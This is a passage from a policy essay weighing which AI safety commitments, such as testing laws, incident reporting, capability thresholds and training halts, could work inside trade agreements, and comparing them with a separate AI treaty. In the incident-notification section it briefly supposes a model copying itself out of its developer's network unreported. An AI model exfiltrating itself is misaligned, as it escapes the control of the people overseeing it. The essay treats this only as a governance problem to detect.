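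The table tests each commitment against the conditions that a trade agreement needs in order to work well.

| Commitment | Does it concern something traded? | Can others see a breach? | Would retaliation hit the responsible party? | Could the necessary countries join? | Can governments update it quickly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing law | Yes, models on sale | A missing law, yes; weak enforcement, rarely | Partly, through the government's exporters | Yes, though it matters most with developers' home countries | Yes, if an annex holds the details |
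| Recognition of evaluations | Yes | Yes, the rejected developer would complain | Yes | Yes, two are enough | Yes, through the institutes |
| Incident notification | Not always | Only if the incident leaks | Partly, if the government knew | Some, but it needs countries with developers or large data centres | Yes |
| Capability thresholds | Yes, when they apply to sales | Only with agreed tests | Partly | Some, but it needs developers' home countries | Only in an annex |
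| Halt to training | No | Sometimes | No | No, it needs both the United States and China | With difficulty |

#### Recognition of evaluations

This commitment passes every test. If Chile refused to accept an American evaluation, the developer would know at once and could show how many sales it had lost. Even a small agreement would be useful. Importing countries might want one because, as Scholefield and colleagues explain, an institute may only be able to carry out evaluations that need deep access and security clearance on models developed in its own country. Recognition would let Chile rely on results it could not produce itself.

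But a promise to accept other countries' tests does not oblige anyone to test models. It could even lower standards if developers took their models to the most lenient institute. The parties could reduce this risk by agreeing on minimum methods, reviewing each other's institutes and letting an importing country suspend recognition if it had evidence that a test was weak.

#### A duty to have a testing law

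This commitment passes with a different remedy. Anyone can check whether a country has passed the law, but it is harder to check whether officials apply it properly. The chapter should therefore require each government to publish a list of the models it has evaluated and the methods it used. A developer that had paid for a proper test would have a reason to report a rival that had avoided one.

Ordinary retaliation is a poor remedy for breaking an AI safety commitment, because it is limited to the value of lost trade and the breach may not reduce trade at all. CAFTA-DR's labour chapter instead set a penalty of up to $15 million a year, which the parties would spend on improving labour rights in the country at fault. An AI chapter could direct a similar payment to a testing laboratory. A penalty of that size would matter to Guatemala but not to the United States, so the parties would also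 need the power to suspend sales of untested models.

Governments would still have to want the commitment. The US government relies on voluntary arrangements with its developers and would probably refuse to promise a testing law. Chile and Malaysia could adopt the chapter without the United States and test American models entering their markets, as under the example law. They would gain a shared standard and a larger combined market, but no influence over work inside American laboratories.

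#### Incident notification

To comply with this commitment, a government needs only an official who receives reports and passes them on. Trade agreements already contain many duties to notify. But a breach is hard to detect, because it consists of failing to report. If a model copied itself out of a developer's network and the developer told nobody, the developer's government would have nothing to report and other governments would not know to ask.

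As a partial solution, Scholefield and colleagues suggest requiring companies to report harm from AI and giving citizens a way to report it too. A trade agreement could require such a system and protect employees who use it. If an incident damaged a hospital in another country, the victims could also report it to their own government, which could compare their account with the information it had received.

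The chapter would have to define a serious incident carefully. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report from a Beijing-based forum, cites OECD data showing that documented AI incidents rose from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024. These incidents range from privacy violations to security failures. If governments had to report every one to each other, officials could easily miss the few that involved a dangerous frontier model.

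The commitment to report AI incidents is therefore acceptable as a light obligation, though a dispute panel could seldom enforce it. It would be more useful among countries that already trusted each other, because a government that expected a trade penalty for admitting an incident might not report it. Negotiators should penalise only the failure to report, not the incident itself.

#### Capability thresholds

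Fixed thresholds need updating faster than a treaty can be amended. The simplest kind is based on the number of calculations used in training, and the treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed set their lowest regulatory threshold anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵, a ten-thousandfold range. Any such number soon becomes outdated because better algorithms let developers achieve more with the same amount of computing. Heim and Koessler, cited in the review, recommend revising thresholds as often as every couple of months, and no parliament could ratify an amended treaty that quickly.

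Thresholds based on dangerous abilities would stay useful longer but cause more disputes. A model that cannot do a dangerous task in a good test is probably safe in that respect, but a model that can answer difficult biology questions may still be unable to help a beginner build a weapon. A government that wanted to protect its leading developer could therefore accept the test result but dispute its meaning.

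The best reply is to put thresholds in an annex and let a committee revise them, with each revision taking effect on a set date unless enough governments object. The International Maritime Organization, which sets safety rules for ships, already updates some technical rules this way. AI institutes could propose a new threshold, and governments would have perhaps 60 days to oppose it. The commitment could pass with such a procedure, though a government might hesitate to accept trade penalties under a rule that its parliament had never approved.

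#### A halt to training

This commitment fails almost every test. A developer that is training a model has not sold anything yet, and retaliation would come far too late. Even the USMCA's factory system, which is fairly quick, takes months, and the developer could finish the model in that time. A country would also be reluctant to stop its own developers unless it knew that its main rival was stopping too, and no trade agreement joins the United States and China.

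Foreign governments might see some signs of a breach. Scholefield and colleagues list satellite images, infrared sensors and records of electricity use as ways to find large data centres. These methods can show that a building uses a lot of power but not which model the developer is training inside it. Researchers have proposed chips that detect unauthorised use, but the technology needs more work, and governments might have to replace or modify chips already in use.

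The best defence of trade agreements is that they could help governments notice dangerous training even if they could not stop it. Chips and cloud computing are both traded, so a safety chapter could require chip makers to report large sales, and cloud companies to verify their customers' identities and report unusually large training projects. In the running example, Malaysia would then learn if the company began to train a new model in the data centre instead of running the old one. Governments would need another agreement to decide what Malaysia should do next.

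### A separate AI treaty as the alternative

Many people who want to halt dangerous training favour a dedicated treaty. Scholefield and colleagues recommend one that would require public bodies to evaluate large models at set intervals during development. Inspectors could visit data centres, including at short notice when they suspected a breach. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows similar inspections. Ideally, the rules would also cover military models, which trade agreements usually don't cover.

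A separate treaty would let the United States and China agree on AI without first settling their disputes over tariffs, farm products and market access. It would still need both countries to join, so the political problem would remain. Some of the reviewed proposals suggest that a treaty between two countries may be more feasible at first than a global one. The campaign group PauseAI would prioritize the United States and China, then the EU.

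A framework convention is a slower alternative that could include more countries. Governments would begin with general duties and add detailed protocols later, as they did with the UN's climate convention. Maas and Villalobos, whose work Scholefield and colleagues review, like this design because it lets governments make precise commitments where they agree and leave the rest vague. The vague parts could stay vague, so Maas and Villalobos would list the planned protocols in the convention itself, with deadlines for negotiating them.

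The World Internet Conference wants a system centred on the United Nations. Yi Zeng, who chaired a roundtable at Bletchley, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led its report. The contributors include experts from Alibaba Cloud and Tencent, so the idea has some support inside the Chinese AI industry. The US is unlikely to support the idea while its government rejects global governance of AI.

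Some American writers are wary of any new AI treaty. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, compares the pursuit of AI to the technological rivalry of the Cold War. It warns that even well-intended agreements limiting the development or spread of American AI could have unintended consequences. The same objection would apply to a safety chapter that bound the United States, and American developers would recognize the chapter's effect even if it were part of a trade deal.

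Supporters of the trade route can cite the review by Hoffman and others, which favoured treaties with enforcement. *Ethical and Practical Considerations for an Agreement to Ensure Equitable Vaccine Access* applies the finding to health and argues that a vaccine treaty without enforcement is unlikely to work. This is a good argument for giving an AI treaty penalties, but a weaker one for putting AI duties into FTAs. The Guatemalan workers lost despite having a trade treaty with penalties, and the trade treaties that succeeded were mostly aimed at trade itself.

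Governments could combine a dedicated AI treaty with trade agreements. The treaty would define the duties and provide expert inspectors, and trade agreements would refer to it, as the EU–Korea agreement refers to the ILO. A country that broke the treaty could lose trade benefits without a trade panel having to decide whether a model was dangerous. The treaty would need to come first. The EU could hold South Korea to the ILO's standards only because other governments had already spent decades writing them.
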